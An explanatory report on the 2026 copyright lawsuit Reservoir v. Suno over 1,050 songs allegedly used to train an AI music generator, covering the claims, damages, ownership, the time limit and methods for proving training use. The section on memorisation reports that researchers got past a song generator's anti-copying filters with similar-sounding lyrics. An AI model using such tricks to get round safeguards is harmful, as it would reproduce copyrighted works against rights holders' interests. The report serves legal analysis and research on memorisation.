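# Reservoir v. Suno: the $157.5 million lawsuit over 1,050 songs used to train a music generator

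## What is the lawsuit about, and who are the parties?

*Reservoir Media Management, Inc. v. Suno, Inc.* is a copyright lawsuit filed on 21 October 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the federal trial court in San Francisco. The plaintiff, Reservoir, is a music publisher in New York. The defendant, Suno, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a service that turns a typed request into a complete song. Reservoir alleges that Suno copied 1,050 of its songs without permission to train the AI models behind that service. It seeks up to $157.5 million on its main claim.

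No court has ruled on any part of this lawsuit yet. Most of what the public knows about how Suno handled these songs comes from the complaint, the document a plaintiff files to start a lawsuit, and it gives only that side's allegations.

### The filing

*Reservoir sues Suno for $157.5m over 1,050 songs in AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the court papers in case 3:26-cv-12305. Richard S. Busch of Adams & Reese in Nashville signed the 28-page complaint, and Skaggs Faucette of San Francisco also represents Reservoir. Busch is well known for representing Marvin Gaye's family in the "Blurred Lines" case. Reservoir has demanded a jury, so jurors will decide the disputed facts if the case goes to trial.

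The three plaintiffs belong to the same corporate group. Reservoir Media Management, Inc., the American company, owns Reservoir Media Management (UK) Limited, which owns Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. Limited, a firm that carries the name of an old New York publishing house. Their parent company, Reservoir Media, Inc., is listed on Nasdaq and is not a plaintiff. "Reservoir" here means the three plaintiffs, except where the subject is the group's finances.

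Suno, Inc. is the only defendant, although Reservoir also makes allegations about Bright Data, which sells proxy services (a proxy is a computer that passes on requests so that websites receive its address instead of the requester's). On 31 August, seven weeks before Reservoir sued, the same two law firms filed Gerencia 360 Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against both Suno and Bright Data in the same court.

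Reservoir filed two lawsuits in that court on 21 October. The other suit, against the AI company Anthropic, concerns the lyrics to 853 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

### Reservoir and its income

A music publisher deals in songs as written. It signs songwriters or buys the rights to existing songs, then licenses the songs, collects the fees and pays the writers their share. Reservoir says in the complaint that it does this for tens of thousands of compositions and recordings. It also has a smaller recordings business, like that of a record label.

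Music Business Worldwide, a trade news site, reported that the group took in $175.7 million in the financial year that ended in March 2026, including $116.8 million from publishing. So about two thirds of its revenue came from songs rather than recordings. The $157.5 million that Reservoir seeks on its main claim is close to 90 percent of the group's revenue for that year.

Reservoir's publishing income for April to June 2026 was $26.5 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Reservoir generated $41.5M in calendar Q2, up 12% YoY*. Digital income, mostly from streaming, made up $15.4 million of this. Performance fees, which radio stations, broadcasters and venues pay, brought in $5.6 million. Synchronization, the use of songs in films, television programmes, advertisements and games, brought in $4.0 million. Mechanical royalties, which labels pay when they make copies such as CDs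 and vinyl records, came to $0.6 million, and other sources to $0.9 million.

A song generator probably competes with a publisher most directly in synchronization. An advertiser who needs thirty seconds of cheerful country music can license an existing song or type a request into Suno. Rijo lists soundtracks, jingles and advertisements among the things people make with such tools. The quarterly figures do not show whether Reservoir has lost any business this way.

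Reservoir was growing when it sued. Its revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026 was $49.9 million, up ten percent from a year earlier, or four percent without newly bought catalogues. Schwenger (2026), in *Reservoir Media steigert Umsatz um vier Prozent*, also reports that during the quarter Reservoir bought rights in the catalogue of the jazz composer Billy Strayhorn, whose "Lush Life" is among the songs named in the complaint. When Reservoir published its April-to-June results that summer, a board committee was still weighing two rival offers to take the company off the stock market, at between $10 and $11 a share.

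### Suno's product

A Suno user types a description, such as a style, mood or subject, and gets back a track with singing and accompaniment. Users can also supply their own lyrics. The company offers limited use for free and sells subscriptions for more.

Suno has replaced its models several times. In September 2026, two of the three largest record companies accused it of finding a roundabout way to train its v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Reservoir's accusation covers the company's various models, according to Schwarzkopp (2026) in *Reservoir Media verklagt Suno*.

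Suno has signed licensing agreements with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, three music companies much larger than Reservoir. Reservoir says it never gave Suno permission to use its songs.

### A song and a recording of it

The lawsuit is about the songwriting in the 1,050 works. Press reports describe them as songs by Johnny Cash, Madonna and other stars, which is a little misleading because the stars did not write several of them.

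A recorded song involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the sound recording. The composition is the melody, harmony and lyrics. June Carter and Merle Kilgore wrote "Ring of Fire", and Johnny Cash recorded it in 1963 for Columbia, a label that Sony Music now owns. Cash's recording has a separate copyright from the composition. June Carter's sister Anita had recorded the song before Cash did, and dozens of singers have recorded it since. Each version is a new sound recording of the same composition. Songwriters and publishers usually hold the rights in compositions, while record labels usually hold the rights in recordings.

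Reservoir is suing over compositions. It does not claim to own Cash's record, but it can object to the copying of it because the record contains Carter and Kilgore's song. Anyone who copies the record copies their tune and words along with Cash's voice, and needs permission for both the song and the recording, or a legal excuse for going without it. The big labels are suing Suno over the copyright in the recordings of the same tracks. Their latest complaint, of 18 September 2026, covers 60,202 sound recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

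Copyright in a composition also protects more than copyright in a recording. Under section 114 of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a recording can object to the reuse of the actual recorded sounds but cannot stop someone from performing a new imitation, however close. A new singer and band who perform the tune of "Ring of Fire" are still using the composition. Since a generator synthesises its audio from scratch, a publisher may have an argument that a label lacks if the output comes too close to a melody the publisher owns.

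The full list of 1,050 titles is in an exhibit to the complaint. In the body of the document Reservoir names a selection, and the relation between writer and performer varies a good deal across it:

- Joni Mitchell both wrote and recorded "Both Sides Now" and "Big Yellow Taxi", although Judy Collins had the first hit with "Both Sides Now".
- Madonna made "Papa Don't Preach" famous. Brian Elliot wrote it, and Madonna contributed some of the lyrics.
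- Glenn Miller and His Orchestra had the hit with "In the Mood", a piece that carries Joe Garland's name as composer.
- Billy Strayhorn wrote "Lush Life", which many jazz singers have recorded.
- Miles Davis composed "So What" and led the band that recorded it.
- Members of the rock band Evanescence wrote "Bring Me to Life", one of four Evanescence songs on the list.

Rijo's account also mentions "Bodies", which the band Drowning Pool recorded, and "Paralyzer", a Finger Eleven single.

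Reservoir says that it owns or exclusively controls the entire US copyright in each of the 1,050 songs, and that each is registered with the US Copyright Office. Songs often have several writers, each of whom may have a different publisher, so a company with tens of thousands of works can easily hold only a share in many of them. That may be why the list is so much shorter than Reservoir's catalogue. A publisher that sues only over songs it fully controls faces fewer arguments about ownership.

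### How a music generator learns from recordings

A computer stores a recording as a long list of numbers. CD-quality sound has 44,100 measurements a second in each of two channels, or nearly 16 million for a three-minute track. That is too many to work with comfortably, so developers commonly compress them first. A separate program turns each fraction of a second of sound into a short code, from which it can later rebuild something very close to the original. The developers then pair the coded track with text: the lyrics if they have them, the genre, and perhaps a description of the instruments or mood.

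A model is trained by making a huge number of predictions about existing recordings. In one common design, it receives the text and the first part of a track and predicts the next piece of code. In another, developers add random noise to the track and the model estimates the original. In both designs, software measures how far each prediction was from the real recording and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the next prediction more accurate. After enough tracks, the weights capture many regularities, such as how a chorus tends to follow a verse or what a muted trumpet sounds like. When a user types a request, the model generates code for a new track, either a piece at a time or by removing noise in steps, and the compression program, run in reverse, turns the code into sound. Companies vary these methods and seldom publish all the details.

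A developer needs the recordings to train a music generator. Someone has to obtain and store a copy of each file, and processing the files creates more copies. Reservoir's main claim is about this kind of copying for training.

It is harder to say what remains in the finished model. Models can memorise passages from their training data, especially ones that occur many times, and reproduce them later, though they do not store songs as separate audio files. Reservoir says copies of its songs may survive inside the model. It wants the court to order those copies impounded or destroyed wherever they are, and its request expressly lists the model's weights.

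In its answer to the labels' 2024 lawsuit in Massachusetts, which Rijo quotes, Suno said that its training data (the material from which a model learns) included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. It also said that it had respected paywalls and password protections, but Reservoir disputes this.

### The three claims and the sums

Reservoir's complaint makes three separate legal claims, called counts. The second and third are based on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which added rules about technical locks and ownership labels to copyright law.

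1. **Copyright infringement.** Reservoir alleges that Suno copied the 1,050 compositions to train its models, and pleads up to $157.5 million.
2. **Circumvention, under section 1201 of the DMCA.** Reservoir alleges that Suno got round technical measures that control access to the music, among them the encryption with which YouTube tries to stop people from saving permanent copies of what it streams. The sum is $2.625 million.
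3. **Removal of copyright management information, under section 1202.** Reservoir alleges that Suno stripped out the titles, writers' names, owners' names and similar data that accompany a song. The sum is $26.25 million.

The amounts come from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). They add up to about $186.4 million. Some reports give that total, while others give $157.5 million.

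The $157.5 million is the maximum for the first count alone. It assumes the highest award US law allows, $150,000, for each of the 1,050 songs. That rate is available only for willful infringement, meaning Suno knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. If Reservoir proves infringement but not willfulness, the maximum is much lower. Reservoir has also kept open the option of claiming its actual losses and Suno's profits instead, an amount nobody has estimated.

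Besides money and the destruction of copies, Reservoir is asking for an injunction, a court order that would bind Suno's future conduct. It also wants Suno to account for all its training data and scraping, the automated collection of material from websites (PayAuthors, *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions*, 2026). Such an account could be very useful to Reservoir, which has to show which songs Suno used.

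### What the two sides have said

Golnar Khosrowshahi, Reservoir's founder and chief executive, said in a statement to Music Business Worldwide when the suit became public that AI must not rely on exploiting intellectual property in ways that violate creators' rights. Where Reservoir believes that someone has used its writers' work without authorization, Khosrowshahi said, "we will hold AI platforms legally accountable". Khosrowshahi also promised support for rules that would let the technology advance while protecting creative work, so Reservoir is not presenting itself as an opponent of all AI music.

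In its complaint, Reservoir accuses Suno of planning to "infringe now, make billions by being the first mover" and settle cheaply afterwards.

Suno had not commented on the suit by 23 October, according to *音乐出版商Reservoir起诉Suno和Anthropic，指控AI训练侵犯歌曲版权* (2026), a short report from the Chinese news service Jiemian (界面新闻). PayAuthors also recorded no response at the time of the filing. Silence in the first days of a lawsuit is ordinary and is little indication of the strength of a defence. Under the federal rules, a defendant normally has 21 days to respond after the plaintiff formally delivers the complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request to waive formal delivery if the defendant agrees.

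## What must Reservoir prove to win on copying?

To win on its first count, Reservoir must prove for each song that it owns a valid copyright in the composition and that Suno copied protected expression from it. The Supreme Court stated this test in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). Reservoir could therefore win on some songs and lose on others. It does not have to prove that Suno meant to infringe, because intent affects only the damages. Suno could concede both points and still win if its copying was fair use.

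### Registration

The owner of an American work has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement. Reservoir says it has registrations for all 1,050 songs. Its lawyers left unregistered works out of the copyright infringement claims in another complaint they wrote, for Gerencia 360 Music, a Californian company that specialises in regional Mexican music. That complaint lists 444 registered works and 730 unregistered ones, which appear only in its DMCA counts.

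Registration also helps with proof. If the owner registered a song within five years of publication, the court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. Suno would then have to produce evidence against that presumption. For later registrations, the judge decides how much weight to give the certificate.

Suno will probably contest ownership anyway. In the labels' case in Massachusetts, Suno (2026) answered on 1 September that it did not know enough to confirm who owned the recordings. It also pleaded that some registrations were invalid and that some material might be in the public domain. Such defences are easy to plead, and they make the other side produce its paperwork. The public-domain defence looks weak against the songs Reservoir names. "In the Mood", one of the oldest, dates from the 1930s, and US copyright in songs of that period can last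 95 years.

### Who may sue

Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act lets the owner of an exclusive right sue for infringements committed while it owned that right. An exclusive licensee counts as an owner for this purpose, but a non-exclusive licensee or an agent who only collects money for the owner does not.

Publishers often don't own the full copyright in a song. Strachan writes in *Can Songwriters Survive the Suno Tsunami?* that many publishing contracts are now co-publishing deals, in which the songwriter keeps a share of the copyright, or administration deals, in which the publisher mainly handles licensing. Reservoir says that it "owns 100 percent or exclusively controls" the US copyrights in its list. For the songs it owns, it can show the documents that transferred the copyrights. For those it only controls, it will need a contract that gives it an exclusive right to authorise copying.

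Songs with several writers raise a further difficulty, because co-writers jointly own the whole song unless they agree otherwise. Any of them can grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, but none can grant an exclusive one alone. In *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a licensing company could not sue over songs when it had acquired its rights from only some of the co-owners.

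Co-ownership could also give Suno a defence. If BMG owned part of a song on Reservoir's list, Suno might argue that its deal with BMG covered the song, at least for copying after the deal. Reservoir's claim to full control, if true, would defeat that argument. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill sues Suno and Anthropic for up to $1bn apiece*, Round Hill Music, another publisher that has sued Suno, claims works that it owns or controls "in whole or in part". Round Hill may therefore face more of these disputes.

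The date Reservoir acquired a song could also cause it trouble. Reservoir announced a deal for Miles Davis's publishing catalogue in September 2025, and Davis's "So What" is on its list. If Suno copied the song in 2023, Reservoir needs to show either that it already controlled the song then or that the seller also transferred the right to sue over past infringements. Buyers of catalogues commonly ask for that right. Reservoir needs to show the same for any other song it acquired after Suno began training.

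### The separate acts of copying

Developing and running a music generator can involve at least five kinds of copying, and a publisher can plead each as an infringement:

- Downloading the track. Reservoir alleges that Suno stream-ripped YouTube, meaning that it saved permanent copies of what the site offers only for streaming, and that it scraped other streaming and lyrics services, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions, alleging stream-ripping from YouTube* (2026).
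- Putting the track into a dataset. Reservoir calls it "a near certainty" that its songs went into Suno's training sets, as Rijo reports.
- Storing copies on servers. Reservoir's request for impoundment or destruction covers copies in Suno's "internal repositories" and "server infrastructure", Music Business Worldwide reports.
- Processing the track during training, which is central to Reservoir's claim. The Ninth Circuit has treated a work loaded into a computer's memory as a copy since 1993.
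- Generating an output that contains part of the song. PayAuthors mentions no such claim in its summary of Reservoir's complaint.

Gerencia pleads all five. It alleges that scraping, assembling datasets, making permanent server copies and processing them are each separate infringements, and it adds another allegation about outputs. This division helps a plaintiff because a judge could find, for example, that training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of downloaded songs was not.

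For the first four acts, if Reservoir can show that Suno used a recording of the song, it should have little trouble showing that Suno took protected expression. A file of a whole track normally contains the whole tune and all the lyrics. Suno pleaded in the labels' case that any copying was *de minimis*, or too trivial to count, but that is hard to reconcile with downloading complete songs.

Suno has already admitted much of the conduct. In its September answer, it said it had used YT-DLP, a free download program, to take audio from YouTube as training data, and had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings. It repeated the YouTube admission on 20 October, the day before Reservoir sued, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). Suno made these statements in other cases, so they do not settle the facts in this one, but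 Reservoir can offer them as evidence. The main factual dispute will probably be whether the 1,050 songs were among those tens of millions of recordings.

Where any copying took place could also matter, because US copyright law does not cover copying done entirely abroad. Gerencia says that Suno trained its models on servers owned by Oracle, a cloud computing company with machines in San Jose and several other American locations, as well as in Mexico and Canada.

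Courts may disagree about whether a trained model is a copy. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled largely for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, in its case against Suno. The court held that storing protected songs in the model infringed the reproduction right, according to CMS's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Case Tracker*. The judgment is not final and does not bind American courts. Reservoir does not need to show that the model is a copy to prove infringement, since the downloads and dataset copies would be enough. It would need to show this to justify destroying the model's weights as unlawful copies.

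### Why outputs expose Suno more to publishers than to labels

Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, an imitation does not infringe a sound recording if every sound in it is newly made. *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges To AI Music Suits* (Moreno, 2025) explains that this rule allowed Taylor Swift to re-record her old albums even though someone else owned the original recordings.

Suno relies heavily on section 114(b). In its motion to dismiss a suit by the musician Tony Justice and other independent artists, it makes the broad claim that a new recording can infringe an old one only if it borrows the original's actual sounds (Suno, 2025). An artist who owned only a recording would therefore have to find something like a sample in Suno's output. Suno says its output contains no samples because its tool "exclusively generates new sounds", according to Music Business Worldwide's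 *Suno argues none of the millions of tracks made on its platform*.

Compositions have no such exception. To show that Suno had trained on Chuck Berry's recording of "Johnny B. Goode", the labels gave it the song's lyrics and a prompt for 1950s rock and roll. Suno returned a track that closely followed the original's rhythm and melodic shape, but the labels did not claim that this track infringed their rights. Suno replied that BMG Rights Management and Music Services Inc. owned the composition, and neither was a plaintiff. Those owners could have claimed that the track infringed their rights.

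Moreno also quotes a lawyer who wonders whether AI imitations might qualify for the compulsory licence that lets musicians record cover versions without the publisher's consent. Anyone using that licence must follow a set procedure, pay royalties, and keep the song's basic melody and fundamental character. A system that generates a tune without identifying its source would have trouble meeting these conditions.

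A claim about outputs is harder to prove than one about training. Reservoir has to show that the output is substantially similar to the protected parts of the song, and copyright doesn't protect common chord progressions and rhythms. For that reason, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim in 2024 that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" infringed "Let's Get It On". Even a famous passage may not belong to the song's owner. Wingy Manone's 1930 recording "Tar Paper Stomp" has much the same riff as the later song "In the Mood", so a Suno track that used only the riff might not infringe "In the Mood".

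Songwriters' organisations and musicians have nevertheless begun to sue over outputs. SOCAN, the Canadian music rights organisation, alleges that Suno generated and streamed tracks that copy its members' songs (Singh, *SOCAN sues AI music platform Suno over allegedly infringing music outputs*, 2026). In the Justice case, Suno argued that the plaintiffs had to identify the particular outputs that copied their songs. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV disagreed in August 2026 (MLex, *Suno narrows AI music claims in US*, 2026). The plaintiffs had supplied about 100 examples of outputs that resembled other people's songs, along with remarks by Suno's chief executive, and the judge found this enough to let the claim proceed (Loeb & Loeb, *Justice v. Suno, Inc*, 2026). The ruling concerned only what a complaint must contain, and at trial the plaintiffs will need evidence about their own songs.

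### "Ring of Fire" as an example

Suppose a user asks Suno for a country song about a man who has lost his truck, with mariachi trumpets and a deep male voice. Suno returns a track whose chorus has the melody of "Ring of Fire" with new words, sung in a voice that could be mistaken for Johnny Cash's.

Sony, which owns Cash's recording, has no claim against this new track under the recording copyright if Suno synthesised every sound in it. Sony can sue over the copy made for training if Suno trained on Cash's record. Reservoir can sue over that copy too, and also over the new track, because the melody belongs to the composition. For its claim over the new track, Reservoir would not need to prove that Suno used Cash's version, because any recording of the song in the training data could have supplied the tune.

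If the melody is different, and only the trumpets, the beat and the voice resemble those on Cash's record, Reservoir has no good claim over the output either, because copyright does not protect a style. Reservoir would still have its claim over the training copy.

The lyrics raise another problem if the user supplies them. Gerencia's main example concerns "15 Besos", which Cornelio Vega y Su Dinastia perform. Suno refused to set the original Spanish words, but it accepted an English translation and produced a song called "Quince Besos". The example has some force because a translation can infringe, but Suno could say that the user did the copying by typing in the words. Gerencia also points to the shared genre and male voice, which copyright in a composition does not cover. Its example would be stronger if Suno had produced the melody or lyrics without being given them.

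### The three-year limit

Section 507(b) requires copyright owners to sue within three years after their claim accrues. Reservoir filed on 21 October 2026, so its claims are timely only if they accrued on or after 21 October 2023.

Suno's releases fall on both sides of the date three years before Reservoir sued. Suno said in the labels' case that it launched a beta version in July 2023, v3 on 21 March 2024, v3.5 on 30 May 2024 and v4 on 19 November 2024. It must have copied the music used to train the beta before the three-year cutoff. The copying for v3 could fall on either side, and at least some of the copying for v4 probably came after it. Each new copy is a separate infringement with its own three-year limit for suing, but keeping an old file does not restart that period.

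Whether Reservoir can still sue over the early copies depends on when its claim accrued, which is when the three-year deadline for suing starts. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the San Francisco court, applies the discovery rule, under which the three years start when the owner discovers the infringement or when a reasonably careful owner would have. The alternative rule starts the three years on the day of the copying, even if the owner could not have known about it.

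In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a copyright owner with a timely claim can recover damages however long ago the infringement took place. Sherman Nealy, a music producer, sued in 2018 over uses of his company's songs that went back to 2008. He had spent part of that time in prison, while a former business partner licensed the songs. Warner Chappell argued that even if the suit was in time, Nealy could recover money only for the last three years. The majority rejected that limit, but it only assumed that the discovery rule was correct, and the three dissenters thought it almost certainly was not.

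As the law stands, Reservoir looks safe on this point. Suno would have to show that a careful publisher should have discovered the copying before 21 October 2023. By then, its music generator had been public for about three months, at first through a channel on Discord. The labels did not sue until June 2024, and Suno made its "essentially all music files" statement in its answer that August. Gerencia says Bright Data's role became public only on 15 July 2026, when the news site 404 Media reported on the leaked code.

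In its complaint, Gerencia cites the public debate and litigation over AI training "since at least 2023" to show that Bright Data knew what its customers were doing. Suno could argue that the same publicity should have alerted publishers, but Reservoir would not have learned from general news about AI training that Suno had copied its songs.

If the Supreme Court rejected the discovery rule during the case, Reservoir would lose its claims over copies Suno made before 21 October 2023. It could still seek statutory damages for any song Suno copied again after that date, because the law allows one award per work, regardless of the number of copies. Which of the 1,050 songs stayed in the case would then depend on the dates in Suno's download and training records.

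## How can anyone show that a given song was in Suno's training data?

Reservoir sued without having seen Suno's training data, so it relies on Suno's own description of it. In its 2024 answer to the labels, Suno said that the data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the open internet", as 404 Media reported. Recordings of "Big Yellow Taxi" and "Papa Don't Preach" have been on the open internet for years, so if Suno took nearly everything there, it almost certainly took those recordings.

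### How far the admission goes

For hits, this is a good argument. Reservoir only has to show that Suno more likely than not copied each song, and a famous song has many recordings online that Suno could have copied. If each recording had a fifty percent chance of ending up in Suno's collection, and the chances were independent, the chance that Suno missed all of a song's ten recordings would be about one in a thousand. The chances aren't quite independent, because whatever made Suno's software skip one upload might make it skip similar ones. Still, it is hard to see how Suno could have missed every version of "Ring of Fire".

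The argument is weaker for a song with one obscure recording, because "essentially all" and "reasonable quality" both allow for exceptions. A recording that only paying subscribers can hear might not count as being on the open internet. According to PayAuthors, Suno also said in 2024 that its tens of millions of training recordings "presumably" included the labels' own. That is more specific about whose recordings were used, but it doesn't confirm that any particular song was among them.

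Suno made these statements in August 2024, before it released v4, so they are poor evidence about later models, though Campbell reported that the labels also accuse Suno over v6. The statements also don't show when Suno copied a given song or from which website. Reservoir may need the date because of the three-year limit, and it needs the website for its claim about YouTube's encryption.

### Searching the files

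The most direct method is to look at the training data. A plaintiff can usually do this only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data.

The labels have already shown that particular recordings were in Suno's training data. Before they sued, they accused Suno of training on their recordings, and Suno replied that its training data was "confidential business information", according to UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024). They therefore filed suit with an illustrative list of 560 recordings. In discovery, Suno let them inspect its source code and training data in secured rooms at its outside lawyers' office. UMG Recordings' *Proposed Second Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the inspection. The public version redacts the number of audio files, but there were far too many to listen to, so the labels used Audible Magic, a commercial service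 that identifies recordings by audio fingerprint.

A fingerprinting program typically cuts a recording into short slices, measures a few features of each slice, such as its loudest frequencies, and stores the results as a compact code. Converting the file to another format barely changes the code. The labels made fingerprints of Suno's files and sent them to Audible Magic, which compared them with its database of fingerprints from recordings that copyright owners had supplied. The labels say millions of files matched recordings that they or their affiliates own or control.

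They then picked a subset to sue over. Law360 reported that in May 2026 they asked to add roughly 60,000 recordings to their case, by artists including Billy Joel and Billie Eilish. The judge told them to bring a separate suit instead. That suit, filed in September, lists 60,202 recordings, more than a hundred times the number they started with, and they say they could have listed many more.

Fingerprinting can miss a file if the recording isn't in the database, if someone has changed its speed or pitch, or if Suno no longer has the file. It can also give a false match, for example when a track contains a long sample of another or when the database entry has the wrong name. The labels have not published an error rate for their search, but a court can easily test a disputed match by playing the two files. Suno would also find it awkward to call Audible Magic unreliable, since it uses the service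 to screen music its users upload.

Finding a song in Suno's raw downloads would show that Suno copied it, but not necessarily that Suno trained a model on it. The labels say that Suno cleaned its collection before training, removing material such as duplicates and low-quality files. To show that a song was used in training, Reservoir would need the cleaned dataset or the training logs.

Reservoir can ask for the same kind of inspection. It probably can't use the labels' results, because courts usually restrict confidential material to the case that produced it. The labels' list of 60,202 recordings could help in the meantime. If the list includes a recording of a Reservoir song, the labels have in effect alleged that Suno copied that song.

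### Looking for a song instead of a recording

A publisher has a harder search than a label because one composition can have many recordings. Judy Collins recorded Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now" in 1967, and Frank Sinatra recorded it in 1968. Mitchell sang it on an album in 1969 and again in 2000, more slowly and in a much lower voice, with an orchestra. Herbie Hancock's 2007 version has no words. These recordings all contain Mitchell's composition, but each has a different fingerprint, so a search for the 1969 track would miss the others, as well as concert recordings and home performances on YouTube.

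Reservoir could start with a list of each song's known recordings and search for them one by one. The music business uses one set of codes for recordings and another for compositions, but the data linking the two is incomplete, and amateur covers often have no code.

To find the unlisted versions, Reservoir would need software that recognises covers. This software compares features that tend to survive a new arrangement, such as the melody and the order of the chords. It makes mistakes that fingerprinting doesn't, because thousands of unrelated songs use the same chords. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a study of a music generator that records whose work it draws on, distinguishes copies of recordings from copies of compositions, and counts two tracks that share only a stock chord progression as neither.

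Lyrics are easier to search for. Speech-recognition software can transcribe the singing in Suno's files, and Reservoir can look for its lyrics in the transcripts. Reservoir also alleges that Suno collected lyrics as text from the website Genius, and any such text can be searched directly. A copy of the lyrics alone is a copy of part of the composition. Searching for lyrics doesn't help with Miles Davis's "So What" or Glenn Miller's version of "In the Mood", which are instrumentals.

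Reservoir does have one advantage over the labels here, since it needs to find only one version of each song and anybody's will do.

### Published datasets

Some training datasets have leaked or were public from the start. *The Atlantic*'s AI Watchdog tool lets people search for works in datasets that AI developers have used. The magazine published searchable music datasets in June 2026, and Round Hill cites them in its complaint against Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide.

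A search like this is quick and needs no court order. It can show that a song is in a particular dataset, but Reservoir would still have to connect that dataset to Suno, perhaps through the leaked code or Suno's download records. A song's absence is weak evidence that Suno didn't use it, because Suno could have got it elsewhere. Titles can also mislead, since the singer Pink had a hit called "So What" that is unrelated to the Miles Davis piece of the same name.

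Datasets from Suno would be much better evidence. The labels say that in 2025 ICMP, a trade body for music publishers, gave *Billboard* private datasets showing that Suno scraped recordings from YouTube. If Reservoir could prove where those files came from and find its songs in them, it would hardly need the general argument from Suno's 2024 answer.

### Getting the model to repeat a song

Before the labels had access to the training data, they looked for evidence in Suno's output. They ran the "Johnny B. Goode" test many times and did the same with other famous records, again supplying the original lyrics. They report that 29 outputs resemble Chuck Berry's song and ten others resemble Jerry Lee Lewis's "Great Balls of Fire", with a similar large leap in the voice up to the word "great". Six more contain parts of B.B. King's "The Thrill Is Gone", and one of these opens with the same pitches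 that King sings at one point in his recording.

The labels scored these comparisons generously. They put both melodies in the same key, which is normal, but they also counted a note as the same pitch if Suno had changed it from major to minor. Supplying the lyrics also made a match more likely, because the number of syllables and their natural stresses push any singer towards certain rhythms. The labels say only that the test "sometimes" revealed recordings in the training data, and a jury would want to know how many attempts produced nothing. Running the same test with songs that Suno couldn't have trained on would show how often close resemblances turn up anyway.

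Producer tags, the short spoken or sung signatures at the start of tracks, are stronger evidence. One Suno output, "Rains of Castamere", opens with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, whom the prompt didn't mention. A model is very unlikely to generate that tag by chance. The tag suggests that Suno trained on something CashMoneyAP produced, but it doesn't identify which track.

Moreno reported that Suno responded to the "Johnny B. Goode" example by saying that countless other recordings of the song exist. This is a fair answer to a label that owns only Berry's recording, but it would not answer the song's publisher. GEMA used outputs that resembled its members' songs as evidence in the Munich case.

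Song generators sometimes repeat their training data. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Roh and colleagues got an open model called YuE to reproduce songs by giving it their exact lyrics. Suno has filters against this, but Roh and colleagues got past them with similar-sounding words, such as "Bob's confetti" for Eminem's "mom's spaghetti".

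YuE's developers had found less evidence of memorisation in the same model. In *YuE* (2025), they report giving it 30 seconds of audio and the original lyrics from each of 1,200 training examples, then measuring how similar the results were to the originals in melody. Even the top one percent of scores were well below those for known cover versions. The two findings are compatible. The developers compared whole songs, so a copied chorus in an otherwise new track might not have raised the score much. A model may also memorise a few famous songs while repeating hardly any of the rest.

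Vohra and colleagues ran a larger test on another open model, ACE-Step 1.5. They gave it the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs and no other identifying information, then used cover-detection software to rank all 2,000 original recordings by their similarity to each output. The correct original ranked in the top ten for 5.5 percent of the songs when the model also wrote its own description of the music and 2.2 percent when it didn't, compared with 0.5 percent expected by chance. They listened to some of the successful matches and heard the structure of the original song with a different voice or different instruments. This looks more like copying the composition, which Reservoir would care about, than copying the recording. However, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what ACE-Step was trained on, and the shared lyrics may account for some of the resemblance.

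The same researchers also used a simple classifier to identify artists from the model's internal processing of the lyrics alone. It picked the right artist out of 100 about 34 percent of the time. This shows that the model can recognise an artist's way of writing, but not that any one song was in the training data, since a model could learn Joni Mitchell's style from her other songs.

In all of these experiments, a failure to reproduce a song proves very little. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites evidence that models memorise less when they train on more data, and Suno's dataset is huge. Developers can also steer a model away from copying while it generates a track. Models are more likely to memorise a song that appears many times in the data, so prompting should work best for the most famous songs, but Reservoir needs this evidence least for those.

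Reservoir could design a better test if it had Suno's records. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* describes an audit that gave a model the exact prompt, musical context, beat and key that had accompanied each training track, because this is the most likely way to draw out a memorised copy. The audit found one reproduction that the system's own record had not attributed to its owners. Outsiders have to guess at Suno's training descriptions, but a court could order Suno to hand them over, along with any older models it has kept.

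### Statistical tests

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular item, even when the model doesn't reproduce it. A model usually performs slightly better on its training items than on similar items it wasn't trained on, and the tester looks for that difference. False alarms would be a serious problem in court, so researchers often measure how many training items a test catches while wrongly flagging only one percent of items the model wasn't trained on.

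Existing tests have so far identified few of the clips that music generators trained on. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow and Samiullah, 2025) tried several tests on a model called MuseGAN and found music fairly resistant to them. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models that generate sound or music. On AudioLDM2, which had trained on 29,500 hours of audio, the best test caught 3.5 percent of the training clips at a one percent false-alarm rate, compared with one percent for guessing. On TANGO, which had a much smaller training set, the best test caught about 17 percent. Ten million three-minute tracks would come to 500,000 hours, so Suno's training data is at least 17 times as large as AudioLDM2's, and any one song in it is probably even harder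 to detect.

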